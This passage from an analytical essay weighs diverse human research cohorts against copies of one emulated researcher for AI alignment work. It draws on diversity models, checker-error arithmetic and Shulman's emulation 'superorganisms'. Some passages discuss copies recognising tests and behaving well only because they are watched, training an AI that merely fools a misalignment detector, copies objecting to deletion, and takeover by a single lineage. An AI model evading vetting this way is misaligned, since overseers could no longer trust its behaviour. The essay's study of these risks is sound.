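The random teams won because the ablest agents were too similar. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings, and the random team won on 97.6% of them. On one ring, all nine of the ablest agents used steps of 4 and 12, so if neither step led to a better position, the team had few others to try.

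Page's *Making the Difference* attributes a mixed group's gain in problem solving to combining tools, which can achieve more together than they do separately. One agent's step takes the team to a point where another agent's step becomes useful. This benefit differs from the one investors get by spreading their money.

In the model, choosing agents at random also sacrifices little individual ability, even when the draw is unlucky. In a typical run, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The gap between researchers who can make progress on alignment and those who can't may be far larger.

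### The dispute over the theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain their simulation. It assumes that no agent makes a solution worse, that no agent always finds the best solution, that at least one agent will move on from any solution other than the best, and that a single agent is the best on average. The theorem compares a group drawn at random from the pool with an equally large group of the best performers from a second, larger draw. With probability one, there are sizes of the group and the larger draw for which the random group does better.

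In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem comes close to restating its assumptions. In her example, 50 throws of a die select a group of 50 from a pool of six agents, with repeats, and the group almost certainly includes all six. If the die is thrown 10,000 times instead and only the best 50 agents are kept, they will all be copies of the single best agent, and the theorem assumes that 50 copies achieve no more than one. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool, including its best member, with that member alone.

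Hong and Page open their paper with an organisation that must choose between the 20 top scorers among 1,000 applicants and 20 applicants picked at random. Thompson and Romaniega both argue that the theorem does not apply here, because nobody can hire many copies of the same applicant. The objection seems right, so only the simulation supports choosing applicants at random.

Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem. If two mediocre solutions are equally good, the agents may move back and forth between them and never reach the best one. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule would solve this. Romaniega answers that the group would then get stuck on one of the two mediocre solutions. Assuming that some agent can always find a strictly better solution does repair the theorem. Romaniega argues that the theorem therefore depends on having someone who can make progress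 where the others fail, and that calling this "diversity" is misleading.

Thompson's criticism of the simulation has fared less well. She built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that randomness had produced the original result, since random choices are known to improve many algorithms.

Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they contain the same steps. Grim and colleagues built teams whose lists covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. In this model, the useful kind of diversity is having more distinct moves available, which nine mathematicians who use the same techniques in a different order would lack. Daniel Singer, one of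 Grim's colleagues, also defended diversity against Thompson's explanation in a separate reply.

The theorem assumes that copies of a person add nothing to what one can do, which matters for the choice between a diverse cohort and copies of one emulated person. Romaniega imagines a magic wand that could produce either one Terence Tao, among the most accomplished living mathematicians, or a hundred. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other 99 would be useless. But real copies could divide a problem into parts or continue where another had stopped. Since the theorem assumes that copies don't help, it provides no evidence that a team of them would do badly.

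Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. It assumes that agents can disagree and that one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse. The diverse group then sometimes gets stuck, while a less diverse group with no such member always succeeds. Romaniega does not claim that this theorem describes society either, but it shows how heavily such results depend on their assumptions.

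The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson compares the problem to choosing a relay team, where the fastest runners are the obvious choice. Hong and Page's work still supports the modest conclusion that it is not true by definition that the best individuals make the best team, since they lose in at least one model of group work. It doesn't show how often they lose in reality. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that they provide no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability.

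### When the ablest few do better

On Hong and Page's random rings, neighbouring solutions have unrelated values, but in many real problems a small change to a good solution usually gives another fairly good one. Grim and colleagues modelled this by giving random values to only some of the points on the ring and joining those points with straight lines. When the random points were more than about four steps apart on average, the ablest agents began to beat the random teams. Their advantage was small, such as 0.760 against 0.756 when the random points were six steps apart.

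This change also affected what "ablest" meant. An agent that did well on one random ring was no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so Grim and colleagues suggest calling the top agents the luckiest. On smoother rings, the same agents tended to do well repeatedly, as real experts do. A programme would select people for past success in another field, perhaps mathematics or physics, and hope that it carried over to alignment. In the model, the ablest team wins in roughly the conditions where such success carries over.

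However, giving the agents more moves to choose from reversed the result. When random points were eight steps apart on average, the ablest agents won with moves of up to 12 steps, but random teams won with moves of up to 24. The ablest agents still favoured a narrow set of moves, and this hurt their results more when there were many others to try. A team of top performers may therefore suit a field with a few well-understood methods, while a more varied team may suit one with many possible methods. Alignment seems closer to the second kind of field, since researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like, but nobody can measure how smooth the problem is.

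In its introduction, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research as showing that diversity matters more than ability when a group estimates a quantity, while ability tends to matter more when a problem is technical or mathematical and hard to solve. A cohort would have to do both kinds of task, since forecasting how an AI company will behave is one of the first kind and proving that a training method is safe is one of the second.

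The case for ability is also stronger if much of the work must be done in sequence. If each step depends on the one before in a share s of a project, a group of n equally able people can finish at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as one of them. When s is one-half, twenty people are at most 1.9 times as fast, so one person who works twice as fast as any of them would finish before the group. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT writes that some fields, such as mathematics, are limited by a shortage of exceptionally able people.

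A group that works in sequence can still be varied, since different people can take successive steps. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tested people who each built on the previous person's solution against people who worked alone and submitted their best attempts. Which method did better depended on how complex the problem was and on an aspect of the solvers' skill.

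### Agreeing too early

A group can also fail by dropping a good idea too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in computer models, published from 2007 onwards, in which scientists choose between competing theories or treatments. Each scientist tests whichever option looks better and learns from others' results. Communities that shared every result agreed sooner but were more likely to settle on the worse option.

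A simplified example shows why. Suppose an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows yet that the new one is better. One researcher tries the new method ten times and publishes the results. The chance that it works fewer than five times, and so looks worse than the old method, is 17%. If all nine researchers in the field then abandon it, they will never discover their mistake. If each of the nine instead tries it ten times before they compare results, the chance that it works in fewer than half of the 90 trials is about 2%.

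Zollman illustrated the danger with stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then gave up the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel prize for showing that it was largely right.

Zollman called the remedy transient diversity. A community should keep pursuing several approaches long enough to test them properly, then agree on the best. It can do this by limiting communication or by including people who stubbornly hold to their views. If it does both, it may take too long to agree. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* discusses Hong and Page's model in connection with the same principle.

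Michelini and Osorio (2025) note in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* that later work found limited communication helps only when the problem is especially hard. On easier problems, people who share everything reach the right answer sooner. Alignment probably counts as hard, but a cohort with little time might still have to accept some risk of agreeing too early.

Copies of one researcher would be particularly prone to this failure. They would begin with the same opinion of every approach, so a disappointing result would discourage all of them equally. They would probably also agree on which experiment to try next. A manager could assign them to different approaches, but most would then be working on ideas they all considered second-best. In a more varied cohort, someone might pursue an unpopular idea because they believed in it. A later section describes how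 similar the answers of copied AI systems are.

The scientists in Zollman's model all agree on what counts as a good result. Michelini and Osorio simulated scientists who judge the same approach by different standards. This happened in research on photosynthesis, where Justus von Liebig wanted to improve crops and Adolf Baeyer wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde, yet later researchers used parts of both men's models for their own purposes. The simulated communities did best when their members shared everything they had tried, including approaches they thought worthless, because someone else might find a use for them. Under some conditions, a moderate difference in standards led to more satisfying results than complete agreement.

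But "satisfying" here means that each scientist likes their own approach by their own standards. Whether an AI will stay under control doesn't depend on what anyone finds satisfying. This result therefore doesn't show that a cohort with mixed standards would get the answer right, though it does suggest that members should keep a shared record of failed attempts.

### How diverse teams perform

Studies of real teams have found a less consistent advantage from diversity than Hong and Page's simulation did. *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (Lukas Wallrich and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. Performance had a positive average correlation with demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as education and role) and cognitive diversity (such as values and ways of thinking), but each correlation was below 0.1.

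If diversity and performance both follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.1 means the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would do better about 53% of the time. The correlations were somewhat more positive for complex tasks and for tasks requiring creativity or innovation, which is mildly encouraging for a research cohort. *The Diversity Gap*, a paper on diversity in science, likewise describes the quantitative evidence as sometimes positive, often null and sometimes negative.

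Large effects may cancel out in these averages, such as better ideas in some teams and more quarrels in others. The teams also consisted of ordinary people, mostly doing work with measurable results, so they provide little evidence about nine exceptionally able people looking for one discovery. Still, a programme that gave up a lot of ability to gain variety would be relying on a benefit that has barely shown up in teams so far.

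### When nobody can score the answers

Hong and Page's agents compare solutions by their exact values, so they never mistake a worse one for a better one. Alignment researchers often can't do this. Some of their work comes close, because a computer can check a formal proof, and researchers can plant a fault in an AI system to see whether a new tool finds it. But they can't safely build a superintelligence to test whether a plan for controlling it works.

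Suppose one in five proposed changes to a plan would improve it, the rest would make it worse, and the group accepts every change it judges to be an improvement. If it judges 95% of changes correctly, 83% of those it accepts will be improvements. At 80% accuracy the figure falls to 50%, and at 60% to 27%. A more varied group might propose more changes, but if its judgement were that poor, the extra changes would make its plan worse faster.

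Averaging has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer. If members estimate the probability that a certain AI design will escape control, the identity applies to their estimates whatever the truth turns out to be. But they cannot tell whether their disagreement is helping. Guesses of 90 and 120 are as far apart as guesses of 90 and 60, and someone who didn't know that the true value was 100 couldn't tell which pair had the more accurate average. The group would also have no record of past accuracy to use in giving better forecasters more weight. And many research questions have no sensible average. For example, a compromise between two incompatible safety designs may be worse than either.

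Variety among the people who check proposals may be more valuable than variety among those who make them. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is correct, and each checker accepts every correct proposal and 5% of the wrong ones. With one checker, only 17% of accepted proposals would be correct. More proposers would produce an accepted answer sooner, but that answer would be no more likely to be correct.

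If two checkers must both approve a proposal and their mistakes are independent, 80% of accepted proposals are correct. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure remains 17%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, it is about 38%, so even a modest correlation removes most of the benefit of a second checker.

These figures hold only if the second checker is as competent as the first. If few people can follow the research, widening the panel could make its judgments less accurate. Suppose three members each judge a proposal correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. Their majority vote is right 90% of the time. If six members who can only guess join them, and all nine have an equal vote, the majority is right 74% of the time.

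The six could still contribute by looking for specific flaws. An expert who has overlooked an assumption may recognise the problem once someone points it out, even if the person pointing it out could never have written the proposal. A programme could also test its members' judgement before relying on it, by giving them convincing proposals with deliberate errors and recording which errors each person missed. The results would show which members were good enough to vote and which tended to miss the same errors. The test would still not cover errors that its designers would also make.

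## The case for copying one trusted emulated researcher

The case for copying one researcher depends on trust. If a programme found one person it could safely trust with great power, it could copy that person and avoid the risk of trusting anyone else. The copies would be poor judges of one another's work, though, because checkers who all make the same mistakes catch no more errors than one checker would.

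### How far off brain emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) defines an emulation as a model that behaves as a brain does because it has the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is only a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. To build an emulation, researchers must record a living brain's activity, map its wiring after death from extremely thin slices, and combine the two in a computer model. The largest whole-brain wiring map so far covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human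 brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest human sample mapped in similar detail is about one cubic millimetre, and by 2025 researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

Working models are also at an early stage. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of a fly's brain that steers a virtual body towards food, but the company says the model largely lacks learning and hormonal changes. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120th of natural speed. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that they had to guess the wiring from a coarse brain scan. Stanford's new "digital twin" of the human brain is instead an AI model that scientists will train on brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*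 (2026). Schons expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, but not the next few years.

### Saving and replacing copies

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes how an emulation's owner could keep its loyalties fixed. Shulman was predicting which emulations would dominate a competitive economy, and he thought the outcome could be dangerous. But the people running a programme could use the same procedure to get researchers they could trust.

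The programme would first emulate one person. It could then put many copies through psychological tests and staged situations, while observing the software directly, until it had a clear picture of the person's loyalties. For example, it might give a copy what looked like a chance to steal a dangerous result. The next copy would start with no memory of the test, whereas a biological candidate would remember it and might work out what the panel was looking for.

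The programme would save the state it had tested. For each task, it would start a fresh copy from that state, run it for a limited time, and delete it before experience could change its values. If a task needed background knowledge, a copy could study first, and the programme could save its new state and make further copies from that.

Shulman expects this to raise output as well as trust. If the programme saved the person at their most alert, no copy would have to work tired or bored. He thinks this might increase productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

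A programme could also make the copies more intelligent. It could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of them and keep the best performers, or alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Without such steps, an emulation would be only as intelligent as its original, though it might think faster. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might work. Each successful alteration would produce someone the programme had not yet tested. Anna Salamon, who worked with Shulman on the subject, warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

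### Why copies might accept deletion

Most people would presumably object to being deleted after an hour's work. Shulman uses the word "superorganism" for a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and he thinks some people alive today hold views that would make them suitable members.

The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity, such as the link between a memory and the experience remembered. Someone who agrees might think that being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out.

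Shulman also cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about an imaginary machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer the view that the person dies. As Shulman points out, the question was about a later version of oneself. A deleted emulation would leave behind only other copies of the same original, none of which had the deleted emulation's latest experiences.

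Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions only by their results might agree to be replaced by a copy who would do more good. Even a person who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to cooperate. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will want each to care about the other.

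Shulman expects the best candidates to combine such views with high productivity. This would considerably narrow an enhancement programme's choice, because the most trustworthy person it could find might not want to be deleted. Screening hard for indifference to one's own death might also favour fanatics.

### Cooperation without courts

Copies who kept the same aims could cooperate without laws to hold them to their agreements. Shulman gives the example of a business that has found a way to improve emulated workers. If the improved workers copied themselves without limit, their wages would fall to the cost of running them and the business would earn little from its discovery. A normal business would need patents and courts to prevent this. Members of a superorganism could choose not to make extra copies, because they would all want the business to earn enough to pay for further research.

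An enhancement programme has a similar problem with leaks. If every copy wanted the research to stay secret until it was safe, the programme would rely much less on guards and contracts. Shulman adds that copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force, a concentration of power discussed in the next section. Governments that distrust each other could also use joint teams of copies from several lineages to enforce treaties.

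### Turning a short lead into a long one

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon also argues that emulated researchers would have more time to work on safety. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. If an AI project had a similar lead and emulated researchers who thought a thousand times faster than biological people, those four years would give them 4,000 years to design safety measures.

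This assumes a very large improvement in speed. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, a four-year lead would give an emulated researcher only 12 days of thought. Faster thinking also would not speed up the computers running the researchers' experiments. If training an AI system took a month, the wait would feel like about 82 years to a researcher living a thousand times faster. Salamon sees an advantage in this, because an AI that seemed to run slowly would be easier to keep track of. But most of the 4,000 years would go into theory.

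Salamon is also unsure that emulation would make the world safer. Emulated researchers could speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI, and a single family of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. The brain research behind emulation would also help people build brain-like AI, and Salamon is least certain whether emulation could come first. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* adds that humanity might have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one, first to emulations and then to more capable AI. The global halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would reduce these dangers only if it also restrained the emulations.

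### Aligning one mind or many

Millidge, who thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI, makes a parallel argument about software. A trained AI is a set of numbers, known as weights, which its developers can copy perfectly, so they have to align only one set and can then use copies throughout the economy. People vary naturally, and nobody can easily copy one particularly well-aligned human, so a programme would have to align each enhanced person separately. It could reduce the variation by cloning people and raising the clones in very similar surroundings, but Millidge suspects that chance differences in development would remain.

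Developers can also pause an AI, return it to an earlier state, or run several copies from the same starting point under different conditions. If they find signs of misalignment, they can go back and retrain it until the signs disappear. Millidge concedes that this either removes the problem or trains the AI to fool their detector.

Millidge says that doing the same to a human brain would take advances in neuroscience that essentially amount to uploading a mind. Emulation would be such an advance, so the argument partly supports copying one emulated person over biologically enhancing a cohort. But Millidge also values the fact that developers know how their AI learns and what they have trained it on. With an emulated brain, they might be able to run it without understanding how it formed its values, and they would have had no control over its childhood.

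Put together, the case for copying rests on four premises:

1. A programme can get to know one mind much better by concentrating all its vetting on it.
2. The copies inherit the character that the programme vetted.
3. Resets preserve that character.
4. Copies who share the same aims do not split into factions.

### Vetting one mind

Emulation allows a test to be repeated on someone who cannot remember it, which is a large advantage. Suppose a person would betray the programme with some fixed probability q each time they were tempted. The chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for q of roughly 3/n when n is large. If a candidate passes 20 tests, the probability of betrayal could still be as high as 14%. If 3,000 copies each pass one test, the limit falls to 0.1%. Even then, a programme that exposed 10,000 copies to one real temptation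 each might have to expect up to ten betrayals.

Choosing only one person also lets the programme take its best candidate, although the gain over choosing a small group can be small. Suppose a panel scores 1,000 candidates for trustworthiness and the scores follow a normal distribution. The top scorer will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, while the top nine will average about 2.7. If the correlation between the scores and real trustworthiness is only 0.5, the top scorer's expected advantage in real trustworthiness is less than 0.3 standard deviations.

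The calculation for repeated tests is valid only if the tests resemble what the copies will later face. A programme could reproduce some of those conditions by running a copy at high speed, or by letting a thousand copies live together for a while, and seeing what happened. Power is much harder to reproduce, because testing how someone behaves with control over a government would require giving them that control or faking it convincingly.

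The copies would also know how the programme worked. If it ran 3,000 tests for every real assignment, a copy offered a chance to seize power should conclude that it was almost certainly in a test. Its good behaviour would then be weak evidence of its loyalties. The suspicion would also help keep copies honest in real assignments, but only while they could not tell these from tests. Copies working on alignment would need current results and contact with the outside world, which might be enough to show them which situations were real.

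Shulman's proposal to inspect the software could reduce this uncertainty if someone learned to recognise disloyalty in a brain's activity. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that even a much more basic problem, working out what a brain's circuits do from their structure, is unsolved.

### From the person to the copy

The software could be copied exactly, so the second premise depends mainly on the step from the living person to the first emulation. Current science gives some support to TsviBT's worry that emulation would alter a person's values. Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Hormones and the brain's non-neuronal cells may matter, for example. An emulation could have the original's memories and opinions but lack the dread that stopped that person from hurting anyone.

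Convincing behaviour would not rule this out. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded to Eon's virtual fly. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked, even with a worm's brain. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, accepts that the company's model is not a full copy of a fly. An emulated person might similarly sound right because engineers had tuned the connection between the brain model and its voice.

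Present mapping methods require a dead brain, so the programme could not check the emulation by interviewing the original. It would have to rely on earlier recordings and on people who had known the original, or else treat the emulation as a new candidate and test it from the beginning. Whatever those tests established would then apply to the copies too, but the original's twenty years of decent behaviour would count for much less as evidence.

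Some errors might take a long time to appear. If the model reproduced the brain's moment-to-moment activity correctly but got the rules of learning slightly wrong, a copy could behave normally for a day but no longer resemble the original person within a year. Shulman's short runs would offer substantial protection against this.

### What a reset erases

A reset removes whatever a copy has learned along with any change in its values. The lost learning hardly matters if the job is to check a page of calculations, but someone working on alignment may need years to understand the problem well enough to contribute. Resetting copies every week would split Salamon's 4,000 years into about 209,000 separate weeks of work, and each copy would remember only one of them.

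Copies could leave notes for their successors. If each copy ran for 30 days and needed ten to read the notes, it would have 20 left for new work. As the notes grew, that time would shrink, and once they took 30 days to read, progress would stop. Notes can also carry changes in values across a reset. If a copy became convinced that the programme should seize control of a government and wrote down why, the next copy would read an argument that had already persuaded someone with exactly the same starting point.

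Shulman's solution, saving a new state after a copy has studied, avoids the repeated reading. But the new state also contains whatever else changed during the study. After ten rounds of three years each, the programme would be copying someone who had lived thirty years since it first vetted them. It could test each new state, but a test that can't detect a certain kind of slow change might miss it in all ten rounds.

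A simple model shows how much more a copy's values would drift if a programme waited longer between resets. Suppose the values typically shift by one unit a year. If the yearly shifts are random and independent, their variances add, so the typical shift after t years is √t units. If the shifts all go in the same direction, it is t units.

| Time a copy lives between resets | Time for its overseers, at 1,000 times human speed | Typical shift if changes are random | Shift if changes all go one way |
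|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 10 minutes | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| One year | 8.8 hours | 1 | 1 |
| Ten years | 3.7 days | 3.2 | 10 |
| 4,000 years | 4 years | 63 | 4,000 |

People's values may settle with age, in which case the last row greatly exaggerates the danger, but nobody has lived long enough to test this. 80,000 Hours thinks human motives might not last in an environment as strange as a computer, which suggests that a copy might change more in its first year than in an ordinary year. At the speed in the table, a copy could live through ten years in about three and a half days, so people could supervise it only by pausing it often.

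### Copies with the same aims

Even exact copies can want incompatible things. Two copies of a loyal researcher may both want AI to be safe, but if each also wants to stay alive or to have its own name on the discovery, they are rivals, and their similarity increases the rivalry. Shulman's argument therefore depends on copies whose main aims are impersonal, which is a stronger requirement than identical values. His superorganisms meet it by definition, but a trusted candidate might not. A programme could test this by telling copies that it was about to delete them and watching what they did, though some people would consider the test cruel.

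Copies could also disagree about facts. After five years of working on a safety method, one copy might believe it was ready, while another that had spent those years finding faults in it believed it would kill everyone. Both would have the same reason to act, and each would be confident that the other meant well. Such a disagreement is probably easier to settle than a conflict over values, because the copies would find the same kinds of evidence convincing.

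Long-running copies would gradually lose that advantage. In the model with random changes, two copies who worked apart for ten years would typically differ by about 4.5 units (√20), more than either had moved from the starting point. If their shared character made them change in similar ways, they would stay closer to each other, but both could move away from the programme's aims.

A programme might compromise by letting a few copies run for years and using fresh copies to question them. A fresh copy would know exactly what the researcher originally wanted, although it might not be able to follow the older copy's research. If it found that the older copy had changed, the programme would have to delete a researcher with years of unique knowledge and perhaps close friendships. The older copy might also have good reason to object. On Parfit's view, survival depends on psychological connection,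 and the older copy's connection to the saved state would have weakened after ten years. The more a copy had changed, the less reason it would have to accept being replaced, even though the programme would have more need to replace it.

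## The risks when every copy shares the same mind

Copying one researcher copies whatever the programme failed to notice about her. Months of tests might show that she is honest, patient and loyal, but miss that she cannot bear to disappoint an authority she admires. In an ordinary team, colleagues could learn to compensate for this. But if her copies do the research, review it and guard the computers, everyone in the programme has the same weakness.

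### A thousand approvals from one reviewer

One copy might miss a mistake because it skimmed a page, and the next copy would probably catch it. But if the mistake depends on an idea that the original never learned to question, all the copies will probably miss it. Suppose half of all plans are flawed, reviewers always approve sound plans, and a fraction b of the flaws lies in a blind spot that every copy shares. Each copy catches half of the other flaws, independently of the rest. The chance that n copies all approve a flawed plan is then

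b + (1 − b)/2ⁿ.

As in the engineers' common-cause calculation, adding members shrinks only the second term.

| Who approved the plan | Chance it is flawed if the blind spot hides 5% of flaws | Chance it is flawed if the blind spot hides 50% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 34% | 43% |
| Ten copies | 4.8% | 33% |
| A thousand copies | 4.8% | 33% |
| Ten copies and one outsider | 2.5% | 20% |
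| Ten people with independent mistakes | 0.2% | 5% |

The outsider in the table catches half of all flaws, including those in the blind spot. Each of the ten people is exactly as good at reviewing as one copy. The first few extra copies help a lot if the blind spot is small, because they catch one another's lapses. If it is large, a thousand approvals are only slightly better evidence than one, and adding one outsider helps more than adding the other 999 copies.

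The people running the programme would not know which column described it, because the copies would usually agree in both and could not find their shared blind spot by thinking harder.

Small biases could also build up as copies rely on one another's work. Suppose the original underestimates risks by 10%, too little for a selection panel to notice. If ten copies in turn each base an estimate on the previous copy's, the last estimate will be 65% too low. Ten different people would make errors in both directions, some of which would cancel out. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, warns of something similar in groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into outcomes that nobody wanted.

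### When one argument works on every copy

An enemy who stole one copy could use the programme's own vetting method on it, trying a million lies and restoring the copy to its saved state after each failure, until one worked. The same lie would then probably work on all the other copies. Resetting them would not help, since a fresh copy would not remember how the enemy had fooled the last one. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most emulated people to fear "mind-theft", though mainly because a thief could torture or enslave them or learn their secrets.

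In 1970 a shared weakness allowed a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to destroy about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Farmers were growing many different hybrids, but roughly 85% of the crop carried the same "Texas" cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Breeders had chosen it because it stopped plants from producing pollen, so seed companies didn't have to remove the tassels by hand. The gene that stopped pollen production also made the plants highly sensitive to a toxin from a new strain of the fungus.

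Attackers might exploit the same trait that got a copied researcher selected. A programme might choose someone who always keeps her promises, and an enemy might then trick her into making a terrible one. The maize blight also shows that visible variety can mislead, since the hybrids differed in most of their genes but shared the Texas cytoplasm that made them vulnerable. Seed companies recovered within a couple of years because they still had maize without it.

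Mixing crop varieties can protect them from disease. *Genetic Diversity and Disease Control in Rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) describes a project in which farmers across thousands of hectares of Yunnan province, China, planted single rows of sticky rice, which is vulnerable to a fungal disease called rice blast, between groups of four rows of resistant hybrid rice. Blast on the sticky rice was 94% less severe than in fields where it grew alone, and its yield was 89% higher. Some of the benefit probably came from the extra sun and air the sticky rice got because it was taller than the hybrids around it.

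A simple model of contagion shows why diversity helps. Suppose everyone who accepts a dangerous argument repeats it to four colleagues. If all the colleagues are copies and the argument works on them, more than a thousand will accept it within five rounds. If only one colleague in five is susceptible, each believer persuades 0.8 others on average, and the argument dies out after persuading about five people.

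The analogy with crops is weak in several ways. The farmers in Yunnan knew which rice was resistant, but a programme would not know which of its members could resist an argument nobody had yet made. A field also loses its plants a few at a time, whereas one deceived member who can act alone might be enough to cause a disaster. In that case, a mixture could be worse than a monoculture. Finally, a fungus cannot study its victims, but a clever manipulator could prepare a different lie for each person.

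Copies also have an advantage over maize, because one who saw through a trick could warn the others, and they would have good reason to trust the warning. This would help most against tricks that work only on a tired or distracted mind.

### One person as the whole government

Copies that all share the same aims would be ideal staff for a ruler. Shulman imagines a government that copies one mind's saved state billions of times, perhaps enough for a separate copy to watch every other resident. The government could use the copies to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

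Rulers today depend on many people who might refuse to obey. Suppose a ruler needs 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 12%. If they are copies who always decide alike, it is 90%. In the other 10% of cases, all 20 refuse and the ruler has no commanders left. Twenty copies of someone who believed in the constitution could therefore be a stronger safeguard than that person serving as one officer among 20. But this would depend on having judged that one person correctly, and on who controlled the file used to make the copies.

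Even a good choice of person to copy could become a bad one over time. Regularly resetting the copies would keep the government's ideology from drifting, but also from improving. A humane official from 1800 might have seen nothing wrong with denying women the vote. If copies of that official had run the police ever since, each one would still enforce the law as people understood it in 1800.

A state of copies might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman describes two countries, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own population when the other retaliated. That loss would horrify ordinary citizens, but emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their group might consider the deaths no worse than their routine deletions, because the winner could soon replace everyone it had lost.

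Shulman thinks groups of copies that share the same mind would make it easier for one power to gain lasting control of the world. That increases the danger of a world ruler with bad values, but reduces the danger that unrestrained competition among emulations will gradually eliminate what people care about. He suggests shaping the first emulations through careful selection and testing. However, the joint teams he proposes for enforcing treaties would not depend on trusting one lineage, because each inspector could alert the world independently.

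### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would be so powerful. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he observes that successful species and organisations enforce a lot of loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. Cells in a body share interests more closely than members of a species do, and a team shares values more closely than a nation does. If sharing values were easy and useful at every scale, larger groups would presumably do more of it.

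Keeping every copy of a mind the same might have several drawbacks. A mind's values may change as the rest of it adapts to a job, and copies who learn different jobs may change in ways that nobody can merge back into one mind. A government or company that kept only one version would have to use whoever was best on average, who might be much worse at each task than a specialist. Making people even more loyal than evolution and culture have already made them might also reduce their mental agility somewhat.

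Perfectly matched values would not guarantee good coordination, because people with the same aims can still lack information or misunderstand each other. Property rights, contracts and trade could also give emulations most of the benefits Shulman describes. For example, an emulated worker could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Hanson concludes that groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, but sees no particular reason for them to take over the world.

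This is a strong objection to Shulman's prediction about which emulations would win in a competitive economy, but it is less reassuring about a programme that sets out to copy one person. A dictator might accept less innovation for a police force that never defects, and guards do not need to be as inventive as researchers. Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that strong central rulers would be more feasible among emulations, since a ruler could run faster than everyone else and put short-lived copies in the positions that require most trust.

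For alignment research, though, the drawback Hanson describes could be severe. If the work needs a mathematician, an engineer and someone who understands politicians, a programme with one version of one person would have to make do with somebody moderately good at all three.

### Clans that favour their own

*The Age of Em* calls all the copies of one original human a "clan". Hanson expects emulated people to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Most wages would go to about a thousand highly productive clans, which would discriminate against less common clans. Coalitions of clans might dominate company and city politics.

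Hanson expects organisations to need strong policies against clan nepotism, which he thinks would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is now. Modern companies and governments often forbid people to hire or supervise their relatives, even though relatives may cooperate better than strangers. They give up some loyalty so they can put the best person in each job. Organisations of emulated people would have similar reasons not to rely too heavily on any one clan.

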